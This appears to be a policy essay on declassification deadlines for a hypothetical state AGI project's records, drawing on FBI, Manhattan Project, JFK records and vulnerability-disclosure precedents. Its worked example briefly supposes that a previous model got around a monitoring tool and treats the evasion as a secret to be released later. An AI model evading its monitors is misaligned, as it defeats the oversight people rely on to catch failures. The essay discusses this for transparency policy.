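With a renewable term, secrecy ends after perhaps a year unless an official explains in writing why the information is still dangerous. Under the present rules, delay nearly always favors the agency, but with a renewable term it would open the record to the public.

The FBI's gag orders are a discouraging precedent. The bureau can demand customer records from a company with a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval, and it usually forbids the company to mention the letter. In February 2015, The Intercept (2015) reported that under a new policy the FBI would presumptively end these orders three years after it opened a full investigation or when the investigation closed, whichever came first, with limited exceptions. Later that year, Congress required the bureau to review the orders "at appropriate intervals" and end any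 that the facts no longer supported.

The reviews ended few gag orders. By September 7, 2017, the FBI had made 11,874 reviews, ending 760 gag orders and continuing 11,114, or 93.6%. These figures come from a letter that Heiman (2019), a Justice Department lawyer, sent to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had sued for the records.

Many of those investigations may still have been sensitive, so the figure doesn't prove that the renewals were wrong. But EFF cites an estimate that the FBI initially attaches a gag to 97% of its letters, so the reviews seem to have changed few decisions. EFF blames both the agents and the procedure. Agents apply the same test they used to impose the order. They review each order at most twice, and nobody has to review it again after the investigation closes. The FBI was reviewing about 594 orders a month, while it issued more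 than 850 letters a month even in 2018, a slow year.

Judges have not required a firm end date either. In *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept a company silent about three letters "unless and until the Government informs it otherwise."

If a state AGI project reviewed its secrets every year and renewed them at the FBI's rate, it would still be withholding about 72% of them after five reviews and 52% after ten. Requiring written reasons would make little difference, since officials can copy the previous year's. A limit on the number of renewals would help more. The test for renewal could also get stricter each time. For example, the first renewal of secrecy for a training method might require only that rivals probably don't have it, and the third might require evidence that they don't.

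S. 1541 tried to make renewals rare by requiring the President's personal approval, since no President could consider thousands of records one by one. But the bill also let the President postpone a whole "category of information", so one signature could have covered every training method the project had ever used.

### Release when something happens

In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* recommended that officials mark secrets with an obvious end "Short-term" when they create them. Software would then declassify them after a set date or event, with no further review. The report's example is the 1991 Gulf War, where some of the tactical and operational records could have been declassified immediately after the cease-fire on February 28. In the future system the Board imagined, an electronic record's classification would "self-extinguish"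 on its date.

A state AGI project could declassify records when it deploys a model, cancels a program or fixes a security flaw. Events like these adapt to the pace of AI better than a fixed date does. If a training run failed after three weeks and the project dropped the method for good, it could open some of the run's records the same month.

But the event might never happen. In 1946 American officials planned to share atomic secrets in stages. Oppenheimer's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* describes sharing some information for the first United Nations meetings on the subject, more when a new Atomic Development Authority was ready to start work, and the rest during later stages of its operations. Governments never created the Authority, so the later stages never came. Similarly, an AGI project that used its best model only internally could say for years that it hadn't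 deployed the model.

People can also disagree about whether the event has happened. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, has just changed its rules partly for this reason. Since 2021 it had given a company 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the fix, before publishing the details. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that staff often had to write to a company several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. With AI, the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and these negotiations were becoming unmanageable. The team will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the release date.

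Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter limits three days later:

| Policy | When it publishes a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | After 90 days, or up to 30 days later if the company fixed it in time |
| Project Zero, from November 13, 2026 | After 90 days, fixed or not |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | After 60 days, fixed or not |
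| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | After 30 days, fixed or not |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | After 90 days |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | After 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others |

Both organizations shortened their limits because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Anthropic says a 90-day limit made sense when people could expect a flaw to stay private for months. This is probably the clearest existing case of people shortening a secrecy period because AI had sped up rediscovery, and the same reasoning applies to many of a state project's secrets.

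Both policies allow exceptions. Project Zero has made rare ones for hardware flaws, and Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. Anthropic also admits that it had not published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. A government agency could miss its declassification deadlines too.

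The gradual schedule is worth copying. Software companies told Project Zero that some of them might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. An AGI project could likewise start with longer limits and publish the dates when they will shrink. In the 1990s and 2000s, agencies got used to declassification deadlines being extended.

Tying a release to an event works best when the event can only make the release earlier. For example, a rule could require the project to publish its reasons for approving a model when it deploys the model or after a year, whichever comes first. Then it wouldn't matter much if the project argued about the meaning of "deploy".

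### Release when public models catch up

A capability rule would open records about what a model can do once public models can do the same. If the project were one year ahead of the best public closed model, and downloadable models were another seven months behind that, records about a March 2027 model would open in October 2028. If AI progress sped up, they would open sooner with no change to the rule.

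The precedent is older than the computer industry. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the War Department published a general account of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. President Truman gave the final approval, and the British had also agreed to it, according to Quist. To get into the Smyth Report, a piece of information had to pass three tests, which Quist's chapter *Declassifying Classified Information* sets out:

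| Test | The information passed if either was true |
| --- | --- |
| Is it worth publishing? | It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real interest and help to scientists |
| Could others work it out? | Competent scientists generally knew it, or they could deduce it once they knew that the project had succeeded |
| Would it help to build a bomb? | It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small group could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year |

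The small group in the last test was 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior. Even though no other country had the bomb, the officials were willing to release secrets before a rival had them, if a competent group could have found them in a year or less.

Smyth wrote in the report that the people and their elected representatives should decide the questions it raised, and that this was one reason for releasing it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011). The army also wanted the report released because it showed project staff exactly what they could talk about, which made it easier to keep them quiet about the rest.

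A state AGI project could run the last test as an experiment by giving 15 outside researchers the published literature and good AI models, then seeing whether they found its training method within a few months. If they did, rivals could probably find it too. The experiment would reveal more about the method than comparing test scores could. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, because a rival might have better people or a different idea.

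The main weakness is that people could dispute what counts as a match. Officials could pick an obscure test that no public developer cares about, or say that a rival model had matched the score but not the "overall capability". The project should therefore name the tests, the score and the eligible models when it classifies the record. The rule might release the records when a downloadable model reaches the same score on two of three named tests, or after two years, whichever comes first. A dispute in October 2028 could then delay the records by five months at most.

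The project can publish results without spoiling the tests if it keeps the questions it still uses secret. It could also run the comparison on its own computers, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. When the project retires a test, it could publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest secret. If later models did much better on the published half, testers would know that those questions had leaked into the training data.

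### Different periods for different records

In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the scientist Richard Tolman to draft a policy for declassifying its secrets. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, went through a list of the project's research and production activities and put each subject into one of three classes:

| Class | What it covered | When to release it |
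| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Basic science with little direct use in making or using bombs | Immediately |
| II | Science and technology valuable in peacetime but also useful for bombs | Depending on how likely and how close war seemed |
| III | Information of immediate military use, such as production capacity and the number of bombs | After "a real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare" |

The committee thought close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would "weaken us disastrously" in perhaps twenty. It weighed a short-term gain in security against a long-term loss, which is a better way to choose a time limit than asking only whether a release could do any harm.

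By the end of 1946, reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, a number that many scientists outside the Manhattan Project thought insignificant, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The reviewers had put much of their effort into writing detailed declassification guides. A state AGI project could write its guides before it had a backlog of documents to review.

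The main failure of the Tolman system was that only Class I had a definite release date. Release from the other two classes depended on officials' view of the danger of war, and during the Cold War an official could always say that the threat had not fallen. Officials at an AGI project could do the same with a condition such as "when the race with China is over". They would also be tempted to put awkward records in the class with the longest wait. To prevent this, every class except the most dangerous one needs a fixed release date, and a document containing material from several classes needs a separate date for each part.

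One objection to releasing a document in stages is that rivals could piece the parts together. Staged release also shows readers which parts the project thought were sensitive. The first edition of the Smyth Report included a sentence about an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. The later edition left it out, but the Soviet translators, who worked mainly from that edition, put it back.

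AI makes fragments of information more useful. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a writer who found that AI agents could turn a rough idea of a software flaw into a working exploit well before a public fix was available. Even naming the affected product can therefore reveal too much while a flaw remains unfixed.

But most of a project's records are not clues to an unfixed flaw. No rival could reconstruct a training method from the fact that the director refused a two-month delay. Before each release of technical records, the project could give a strong model on a secure computer the draft release and everything already public, and ask it to work out what is missing. If it succeeds, the reviewer should take out more. If it fails, an official who still objects should have to say which secret the fragments would reveal, because an objection that doesn't name one could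 be made to any page in the archive.

### What could the public learn within weeks?

The shortest limits should apply to the fact that an official review took place and to its outcome. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes such rules for the unpublished federal framework for reviewing frontier AI models before release. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that some tests should stay classified. The government would still publish yearly statistics on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. It would also give Congress unclassified summary reports, and if a review led to restrictions on a model, it would have to announce them promptly and state the basis for them.

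Export controls are a good precedent. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which it restricts a product, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies can tell whether the rules apply to them without learning how the government would test their products.

Yearly statistics would be enough to show whether the reviews were getting longer or stricter, but they would be slow for anything else, since several generations of models can come out in a year. The prompt notices would be more useful to anyone who wanted to challenge a particular decision. They would need a fixed deadline, because an agency can interpret "prompt" to mean several months.

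De Mooy also wants consequences if the reports don't appear. Officials would have to notify Congress or an inspector general and record any waivers in a public log. If the failures continued, the framework would expire or need new approval from Congress. That threat is believable for a voluntary review program but less so for a state AGI project, since Congress would hardly shut down a huge national security program over late statistics. A smaller penalty, such as barring secrecy renewals for ordinary records until the report came out, might actually be used.

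Under an even faster trial policy announced in July 2025 (Willis, 2025), Project Zero would reveal that it had found a flaw within about a week of reporting it, naming the company and product and giving the date on which it would publish the details. An AGI project shouldn't copy this for its own unfixed flaws, because an AI agent now needs so little information to find one. But it could keep a public list of its major decisions, each with a general description and a release date. An entry might read "decision on a training run, March 2027, full reasons due March 2028". People who wanted to request the record would then know that it existed, and everyone could see when the project missed a deadline.

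### An illustrative timetable

The timetable below is an illustration that combines these designs for the imagined state AGI project. No government has adopted it. The exact periods are debatable, but the order of the records matters more than whether a limit is 90 days or 120.

| Record | Latest release | Can officials extend it? | What can stay secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence and outcome of a review, and whether anyone objected | 30 days after the decision | No | Technical findings |
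| Incident summary | 90 days after staff confirm the incident | No | Steps that would let someone repeat it |
| Legal opinion | 180 days after its date | No | Secret facts about the project |
| Approval memo: the decision, the reasons and any objections | One year after signature | No | Technical details |
| Approval memo: ordinary facts, such as the site and number of chips | Two years after signature | No | Sources, methods and unfixed flaws |
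| Capability scores | When downloadable models match them, or after two years | No | Test questions still in use |
| Training method | Three years after first use | One year at a time, up to ten years in total | Nothing, once the limit passes |
| Details of a security weakness | 30 days after nobody relies on the affected tool | Only by confirming each year that somebody still does | Nothing, once the tool is gone |
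| Weights, weapons findings and human sources | No automatic date | Officials review them every five years | Everything except general conclusions |

Each time limit starts on a date that an outsider could later check. The 180 days for a legal opinion therefore run from the date of the opinion, whereas for surveillance court opinions they run from the start of a review. De Mooy found a similar gap in the government's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6: nobody had defined when the 30-day review period began or what would happen when it ended.

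The one-year limit for decisions is partly meant to inform voters. With a one-year delay, they would see the reasons for about 75% of decisions before the next presidential election, compared with 50% for a two-year delay. A six-month limit would be better still for voters, but it would leave less time to remove technical details, and officials would be more likely to have another decision on the same model pending.

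A serious objection to the one-year limit is that people might write less down. The Federal Reserve's committee members became somewhat more guarded under a five-year rule, and a one-year limit would release records much sooner.

The timetable reduces this risk by covering only signed decisions, the reasons for them and formal objections. Drafts and meeting notes could stay closed for five years, so that people could still suggest ideas that might turn out to be foolish. The project could also refuse to start a training run until the file contained written advice from every required reviewer, which would give the director a strong reason to get that advice. Some conversations would still go unrecorded, and no release rule can do much about those.

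Weights and weapons findings have no automatic declassification date because a mistake could be disastrous and nobody can predict when the danger will end. But an official could use this exemption to hide an embarrassing memo by adding one paragraph about a pathogen and calling the whole memo a weapons finding. The project should therefore sort records paragraph by paragraph and publish at least the general conclusion, for example that a model had given serious help with a dangerous virus and the project had restricted access to the model.

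### The March 2027 memo on this timetable

The memo would come out in pieces, most of them long before 2052:

| Part of the memo | Latest release |
| --- | --- |
| The project approved a large training run, and a reviewer objected | April 2027 |
| A summary of how often the previous model got around the monitoring tool, and any harm | June 2027 |
| The request for a two-month delay, and the director's reasons for refusing | March 2028 |
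| The site and the number of chips | March 2029 |
| The training method | March 2030, or March 2037 after seven renewals |
| How the model got around the tool | 30 days after nobody relies on a similar tool |

The April notice would be only a sentence or two, but it might be the most useful release. The reviewer wanted a delay until May, so members of Congress would have a few weeks to ask the director about the objection while a pause could still make a difference. A rival would learn little from the notice, because the power supply of a large training site is hard to hide.

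By March 2028, eight months before the presidential election, the public could read the objection and judge whether the director had a good answer to it. If the June summary had already shown that the monitoring tool failed often, journalists would know what to look for in the director's reasons.

The timetable is most likely to disappoint on the training method. If officials renewed its secrecy at the same rate as the FBI continued its gag orders, there would be about a 63% chance that they would renew it all seven times, keeping the method secret until March 2037, the same date as under the present 10-year default. However, officials could not extend the secrecy past that date, and the rest of the memo would not have to stay secret that long.

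The weakness in the monitoring tool could stay secret for decades if the government kept using similar tools. Each year an official would have to confirm that somebody still relied on one, which would at least be a regular reminder to replace it.

The director could set most of these dates in March 2027 under the present order. But officials could extend them later, and a timetable the project wrote for itself would not prevent that.

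## Who could make a shorter deadline hold?

Congress could make a shorter deadline hold, up to a point. A President could set one by executive order, but any later President could remove it without a vote. Three presidential decisions moved or replaced deadlines for automatic declassification between 1999 and 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) quotes a 1997 commission's finding that, over the previous 50 years, a change of party in the White House had nearly always brought a new classification order, which sometimes reversed the old policy.

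Agencies can also ignore an order. President Obama told them to issue rules for carrying out his by the end of 2010. The Defense Department, which classifies more than any other agency, missed that date without asking for an extension, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The executive branch decides whether to enforce its own orders, as the Cato Institute's *Federal Records Declassification Follies* points out.

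A president who controls declassification can also release records too freely. In July 2026 President Trump said that his acting intelligence director could declassify "whatever" he wanted, and a former official warned that careless releases could ruin cyber exploits or get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). An administration with that much freedom could publish the records that make a state AGI project look good and withhold the rest. A release date set by law would at least apply to the unflattering records too.

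### How far does the President's power reach?

Lawyers who think Congress can't set such a date usually cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. The Navy had denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The Court held that a federal employment board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. It also wrote that the President's authority over classified information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant."

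The Court didn't need that sentence to decide the case, so it doesn't bind later courts, and it doesn't rule out Congress having power of its own. In the same opinion, the Court wrote that courts hesitate to interfere in security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress examined more than 180 judicial decisions on *Egan* and concluded that people had often misrepresented it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The Court had already suggested in 1973 that Congress "could certainly" order new classification procedures, within the limits of executive privilege.

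The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on how far Congress can go in regulating secrecy, but Congress has legislated on it many times, and not always for openness. Title 50, §2675 of the U.S. Code stops the automatic declassification of any Energy Department record that nobody had reviewed by October 5, 1999, unless the Secretary of Energy certifies that declassification would do no harm. If Congress can override a President's order so that records stay closed, it is awkward to argue that it can never override one to open them. The two cases differ somewhat, though, because nobody can undo a release.

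Most laws that favor release only tell agencies to review records on a subject, such as Nazi war crimes or the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and let the agencies decide what to release. For a state AGI project, Congress could set a maximum classification period for each kind of record, require a public reason for every extension, and let outsiders sue. Such a law would probably survive a court challenge if the President could still withhold a truly dangerous record, but a law that exposed a living spy over the President's objection might not.

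Congress can also try to release a record itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, an intelligence committee votes to disclose the record, the President has five days to object, and the full chamber can then decide. A committee could in theory publish the March 2027 memo within weeks. But it would need a copy, and the House seems to have used its version of this procedure only once, in 2018, when the President declassified the document before the full House had to vote.

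### The Kennedy records

The best test of a deadline set by law is the *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*. Congress passed it partly because FOIA and the executive order of the time had failed to make the records public. Agencies had 300 days to review their files. An independent Review Board of five private citizens then had to order each record released unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" for postponing it. Only the President could overrule the Board on executive branch records, and had to give an unclassified reason within 30 days.

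The law required any records still secret to be released in full by October 26, 2017, 25 years after it took effect. The President could postpone a record's release only by certifying that disclosure would cause an identifiable harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest.

President George H. W. Bush signed the law but wrote that his constitutional power to protect such information "cannot be limited by statute" (Bush, *Statement on Signing the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act*, 1992). His successors never had to test that claim over the 2017 date, because the law's own exception gave them what they needed:

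| Date | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| October 2017 | Trump accepts agencies' redactions for the time being |
| April 2018 | Trump accepts redactions again and gives agencies three years to re-review them |
| October 2021 | Biden gives agencies until December 2022 |
| December 2022 | Biden postpones a small number of records again |
| June 2023 | Biden signs a "final certification" with no release date |
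| January 2025 | Trump orders the release of everything |

The June 2023 decision replaced the date with "Transparency Plans", under which information would be released when certain events or circumstances occurred (Biden, *Memorandum on Certification Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records*, 2023).

*Executive Order 14176* (Trump, 2025) then declared that continued withholding was no longer in the public interest. On March 18, 2025, the government released over 80,000 pages in under 24 hours (National Archives, 2025). By April 2026, few known documents still had redactions, apart from tax, court and donated records that the law exempts, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2026* (2026). The foundation, which runs an archive of assassination records, had sued to enforce the law.

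The law achieved a lot, mostly in its first years. The collection has over 5 million pages, and the vast majority were open from the start, according to the National Archives' *Current Status of the JFK Records Collection*. Without the law, Congress's records on the assassination would have stayed closed until at least 2029.

The 2017 deadline was much weaker. The Review Board had been gone for almost two decades, so no independent body could reject an agency's request for more time. The President alone decided, on advice from the agencies and the National Archives, and the law didn't limit the number of postponements. Even the 2025 release depended mainly on a willing President. His order also opened records on the assassinations of Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr., although no comparable law covered those records.

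The main release came nearly seven and a half years late. If the director's reasons for refusing the delay were due in March 2028 and were released equally late, they would come out in August 2035. A law for AI records should therefore keep its review board running as long as any record is closed, and let the President postpone each record's release once, for perhaps a year. Any further postponement should need a vote in Congress.

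### The Social Security numbers

The 2025 release also exposed hundreds of Social Security numbers, many belonging to living people, according to EPIC. The Washington Examiner's *Former congressional staffers’ social security numbers leaked in JFK files* (2025) counted more than 200 former congressional staffers among the victims. Others had applied for security clearances in the 1990s to review records for the Review Board, as The Journal reported in *People named in JFK assassination documents are not happy* (2025).

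The 1992 JFK Records Act allowed disclosure to be postponed when it would seriously invade someone's privacy, and the National Archives normally screens for Social Security numbers. Davisson (2025), a lawyer at EPIC, told a congressional task force that officials had apparently ignored those safeguards in a hurried release. Software can find most nine-digit numbers in minutes, so officials could have avoided releasing them.

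An AGI project's files could contain far more personal data, such as users' conversations with a model or the tax records it trained on. The project should mark this material when it creates a file. If it waits until the week of the deadline, officials will have to choose between releasing the file late and releasing it carelessly.

### Would the records still exist?

Some Kennedy assassination records may be permanently lost. CIA officer George Joannides handled a Cuban exile group whose members had dealings with Lee Harvey Oswald. According to the Mary Ferrell Foundation, 17 months of his reports on the group are missing, and the CIA says he may never have written them. The foundation finds that absurd, given how much money the CIA was paying the group. The 1992 law banned the destruction of assassination records, but it came 29 years after the assassination.

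Federal agencies normally decide what to keep through retention schedules, which the Archivist must approve. A schedule designates each type of record as permanent or temporary and sets how long the agency must keep the temporary ones. Because the 25-year rule doesn't cover temporary records, an agency can lawfully destroy them while they are still secret.

Many agencies keep senior officials' email permanently and most other employees' email for seven years. If the safety reviewer was fairly junior and discussed her objection only with colleagues at her level, the agency could delete those messages in 2034. The March 2027 memo would survive, but the best evidence of why she objected would be gone 18 years before the 25-year rule opened the file.

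Disappearing messages can be lost much sooner. Federal law requires officials who use a private messaging account for government business to copy each message to an official account within 20 days. In March 2025, senior officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal. The national security adviser had set some messages to vanish after four weeks and others after one, which is before the copying deadline. An AGI project could prevent most of these losses by turning off deletion on its own systems and keeping personal phones out of its buildings, though people could still have unrecorded conversations elsewhere.

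Contractors are a bigger gap, because a company's internal discussion of a government project isn't automatically a federal record. Its status largely depends on whether the contract gives the government ownership or control of the material. If the contract covers only the finished model, the company might lawfully delete its failed safety tests. The contract should list the logs, tests, approvals and staff messages that count as federal records, and require the company to deliver copies every month, which would also preserve the records if the company went bankrupt.

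### What would it cost to keep the agents' logs?

AI agents would probably do much of the project's work, and their logs might explain a failure better than any memo. Storing the text would be cheap. If 100,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens (pieces of words, about four bytes each) a second all year, they would produce about 630 terabytes of text. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost about $150,000 a year. If the agents read ten times as much as they wrote and the project kept that too, the total would still be under $2 million a year, a trivial amount for a project that spends billions of dollars on chips.

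The model's internal calculations would take much more space to store. For a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers in each, they come to 2 megabytes per token, or 500,000 times the size of the text. Instead, the project could keep the weights, software and text, and rerun the important parts later. The rerun might not match the original perfectly, but it would usually be close enough to investigate an incident.

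Review is the harder problem. State Department reviewers can handle about a terabyte a year, so they would need roughly 600 years to review one year of what the agents wrote. AI would have to do nearly all of the reading. The project could permanently keep every log connected to an approval, a safety test or an incident, plus a random 1% of the others (about 6 terabytes a year). It could delete the rest, but only some years after the secrecy limit had passed, because a log deleted after 90 days could never be released under a three-year limit.

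### Proving that nobody changed the file

Someone could still edit a record after it is made, but the project could make later changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code or to create a second file with the same code.

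For the March 2027 memo, it could work like this:

1. On the day the director signs, software divides the memo into the six parts that will come out on different dates.
2. It attaches a long random number to each part and calculates a code for each combination.
3. It joins the six codes in order and calculates one final code from them.
4. The project publishes the final code in the *Federal Register*, and libraries and newspapers keep copies. The memo and the random numbers stay secret.
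5. In March 2028 the project releases the part about the refused delay, its random number, and the codes for the other five parts.
6. Anyone can now recalculate the code for that part, join it to the other five, and calculate the final code. If it matches the one from 2027, the text is unchanged.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected that the memo said either "request refused" or "request granted" could calculate the code for each phrase and see which one matched. Dividing the memo first lets people check a redacted copy. Blacking out even one word of a file changes its code, so nobody could check a redacted memo against a code for the whole text.

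The method also works for a very large archive. Software can combine the codes in pairs, then keep pairing the results until one code covers the whole archive. With a million records, a reader would need only about 20 other codes to check that a particular record was in the archive.

Hash methods become less secure over time. The SHA-1 method came out in 1995, and by 2017 researchers had produced two different files with the same code. That attack requires someone to prepare both files together, so it wouldn't let an official in 2050 forge a match for an honest record from 2027. Still, the project should publish new codes for its old files whenever a better method becomes standard.

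A matching code shows only that the file hasn't changed since the project published the code. The code would still match if the director left the objection out of the memo before signing, if the memo contained a lie, or if a second, more embarrassing memo never went into the system.

The project could make omissions harder by numbering its records and giving each person who files one a receipt. If the reviewer filed her objection as number 412 and the archive later went from 411 to 413, everyone could see the gap. The receipt would let her prove that she had filed something, and if she also kept her own copy and its random number, she could prove what the objection said.

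### When an ally shares the secret

A shorter deadline would also be harder to enforce in a project with several member countries, because allies normally share secrets on the condition that the supplying country controls their release. This principle is called originator control. If British testers had discovered how the previous model got around its monitoring tool, the United States would need Britain's agreement before publishing their findings. The findings could also qualify for an exemption from the 25-year rule as foreign government information.

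In Britain, the Public Records Act requires departments to transfer records worth preserving to the National Archives in London by the time they are 20 years old. A 2010 law cut the period from 30 years to 20, and the government phased in the change over about a decade. A British copy of the March 2027 memo would therefore be due in 2047, five years before the American one.

But the British rule has broad exceptions. A department can keep a record longer if a minister approves, and security and intelligence records often stay closed this way. Records that reach the archives can also remain closed under Britain's freedom of information law. The law's exemption for policy advice ends after 20 years, but its exemptions for national security, defense and international relations don't. If the memo contained American secrets, British officials would presumably ask Washington before opening it.

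When every partner has to agree to release a record, the one that wants to wait longest sets the date. If a joint record would open in 2028 under American law and in 2047 under British practice, but a third member has no time limit, the record might never open. Even members that each approve most releases can together block most of them. If each of nine members independently approved 90% of releases, all nine would approve only 39%.

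The Kennedy law handled confidential understandings with foreign governments fairly well. An agency could withhold one only with clear and convincing evidence that it still needed protection and that the harm from disclosure would outweigh the public interest. Agencies still hid some of these details for decades. The passages released in 2025 often named a foreign government, and the Mary Ferrell Foundation says many of the references to Britain and Mexico were open secrets.

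Officials had predicted that releasing the records would do catastrophic harm to diplomatic relations. Eight months after the main release, Ezra Cohen of the Declassification Board said that none had occurred, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Overcoming a Culture of Secrecy* (2025). That is a good reason to doubt similar predictions about old records, but a weaker reason to doubt them about a secret that an ally shared last year.

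Partners in an AGI project could avoid most of the problem by agreeing on release dates in the founding treaty. Each country could object to the release of its own information, but not to the rest of a document. An objection would have to identify the exact words and would lapse after a year unless the country renewed it. If a country didn't answer within 60 days, the others could treat its silence as consent. Some intelligence agencies would share less on these terms, so the treaty might need to exempt information that reveals a source.

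### Who would enforce the date?

Congress has already passed declassification reforms that agencies didn't carry out. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Cohen said that officials seemed to have put one requirement, for a central program to automate declassification, "in a desk drawer". A new deadline therefore needs someone who will notice when a project misses it and can do something about it:

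| Enforcer | What it could do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals Panel | Order an agency to declassify a record | It waits for appeals, has a long queue, and exists under an order that the President can change |
| Courts | Order the release of a record and punish officials who disobey | Cases are slow, and judges tend to defer on security |
| Inspectors general | Read the secret files and report missed deadlines to Congress | They can't order a release, and the President can fire many of them |
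| Congress, through the budget | Cut off money until the record comes out | It may not want to weaken a project it considers vital |

The Appeals Panel has the right expertise to handle disputes over particular paragraphs, and Congress could make it permanent by law. But its members represent departments that may be running the project. An independent board like the one that reviewed the Kennedy assassination records would be better, although a President might challenge any limit on removing its members.

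Courts would be much more useful if the law gave them a simpler question than FOIA does. A judge could ask whether the date had passed and whether the President had signed a valid waiver, rather than weigh officials' predictions of harm. The law should also specify who can sue and how quickly a court must rule. The Mary Ferrell Foundation filed its case over the Kennedy records in October 2022, and parts of it were still pending in spring 2026. By then the 2025 releases had settled some of the questions before the court.

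Inspectors general could check what outsiders can't, such as whether the project has left a record off its public list. A 2010 law already required them to assess how their agencies classify information. The Cato Institute's *America's Secret Government Crisis* suggests having the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, check every year whether agencies comply with a new secrecy law. A President would find that office harder to silence than an inspector general, but it would need guaranteed access to the project's files.

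Money is Congress's strongest tool, and using it doesn't require winning the argument over *Egan*. The Brennan Center recommends setting aside funds for declassification or making agencies spend a fixed share of their security budgets on it. That would help a project that was trying to meet its deadlines, and Congress could add an automatic penalty to push one that wasn't.

If the project's management office had a budget of $200 million a year, the law could withhold 5% of that, or $10 million, for every month that a required record was late. The Government Accountability Office would certify whether the record had been released, since the project could hardly be trusted to report on itself. The cut should not touch security or safety testing, because then the director's delay would make the project more dangerous to the public.

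A penalty like this could encourage careless releases, so the project should have to finish its privacy and security checks 60 days before each deadline. The project could also meet the deadline by releasing an almost entirely redacted page, so the law would need to name the facts that every release must contain, such as whether a reviewer objected and what the director decided. A later Congress could still repeal all of this, but only by a public vote.
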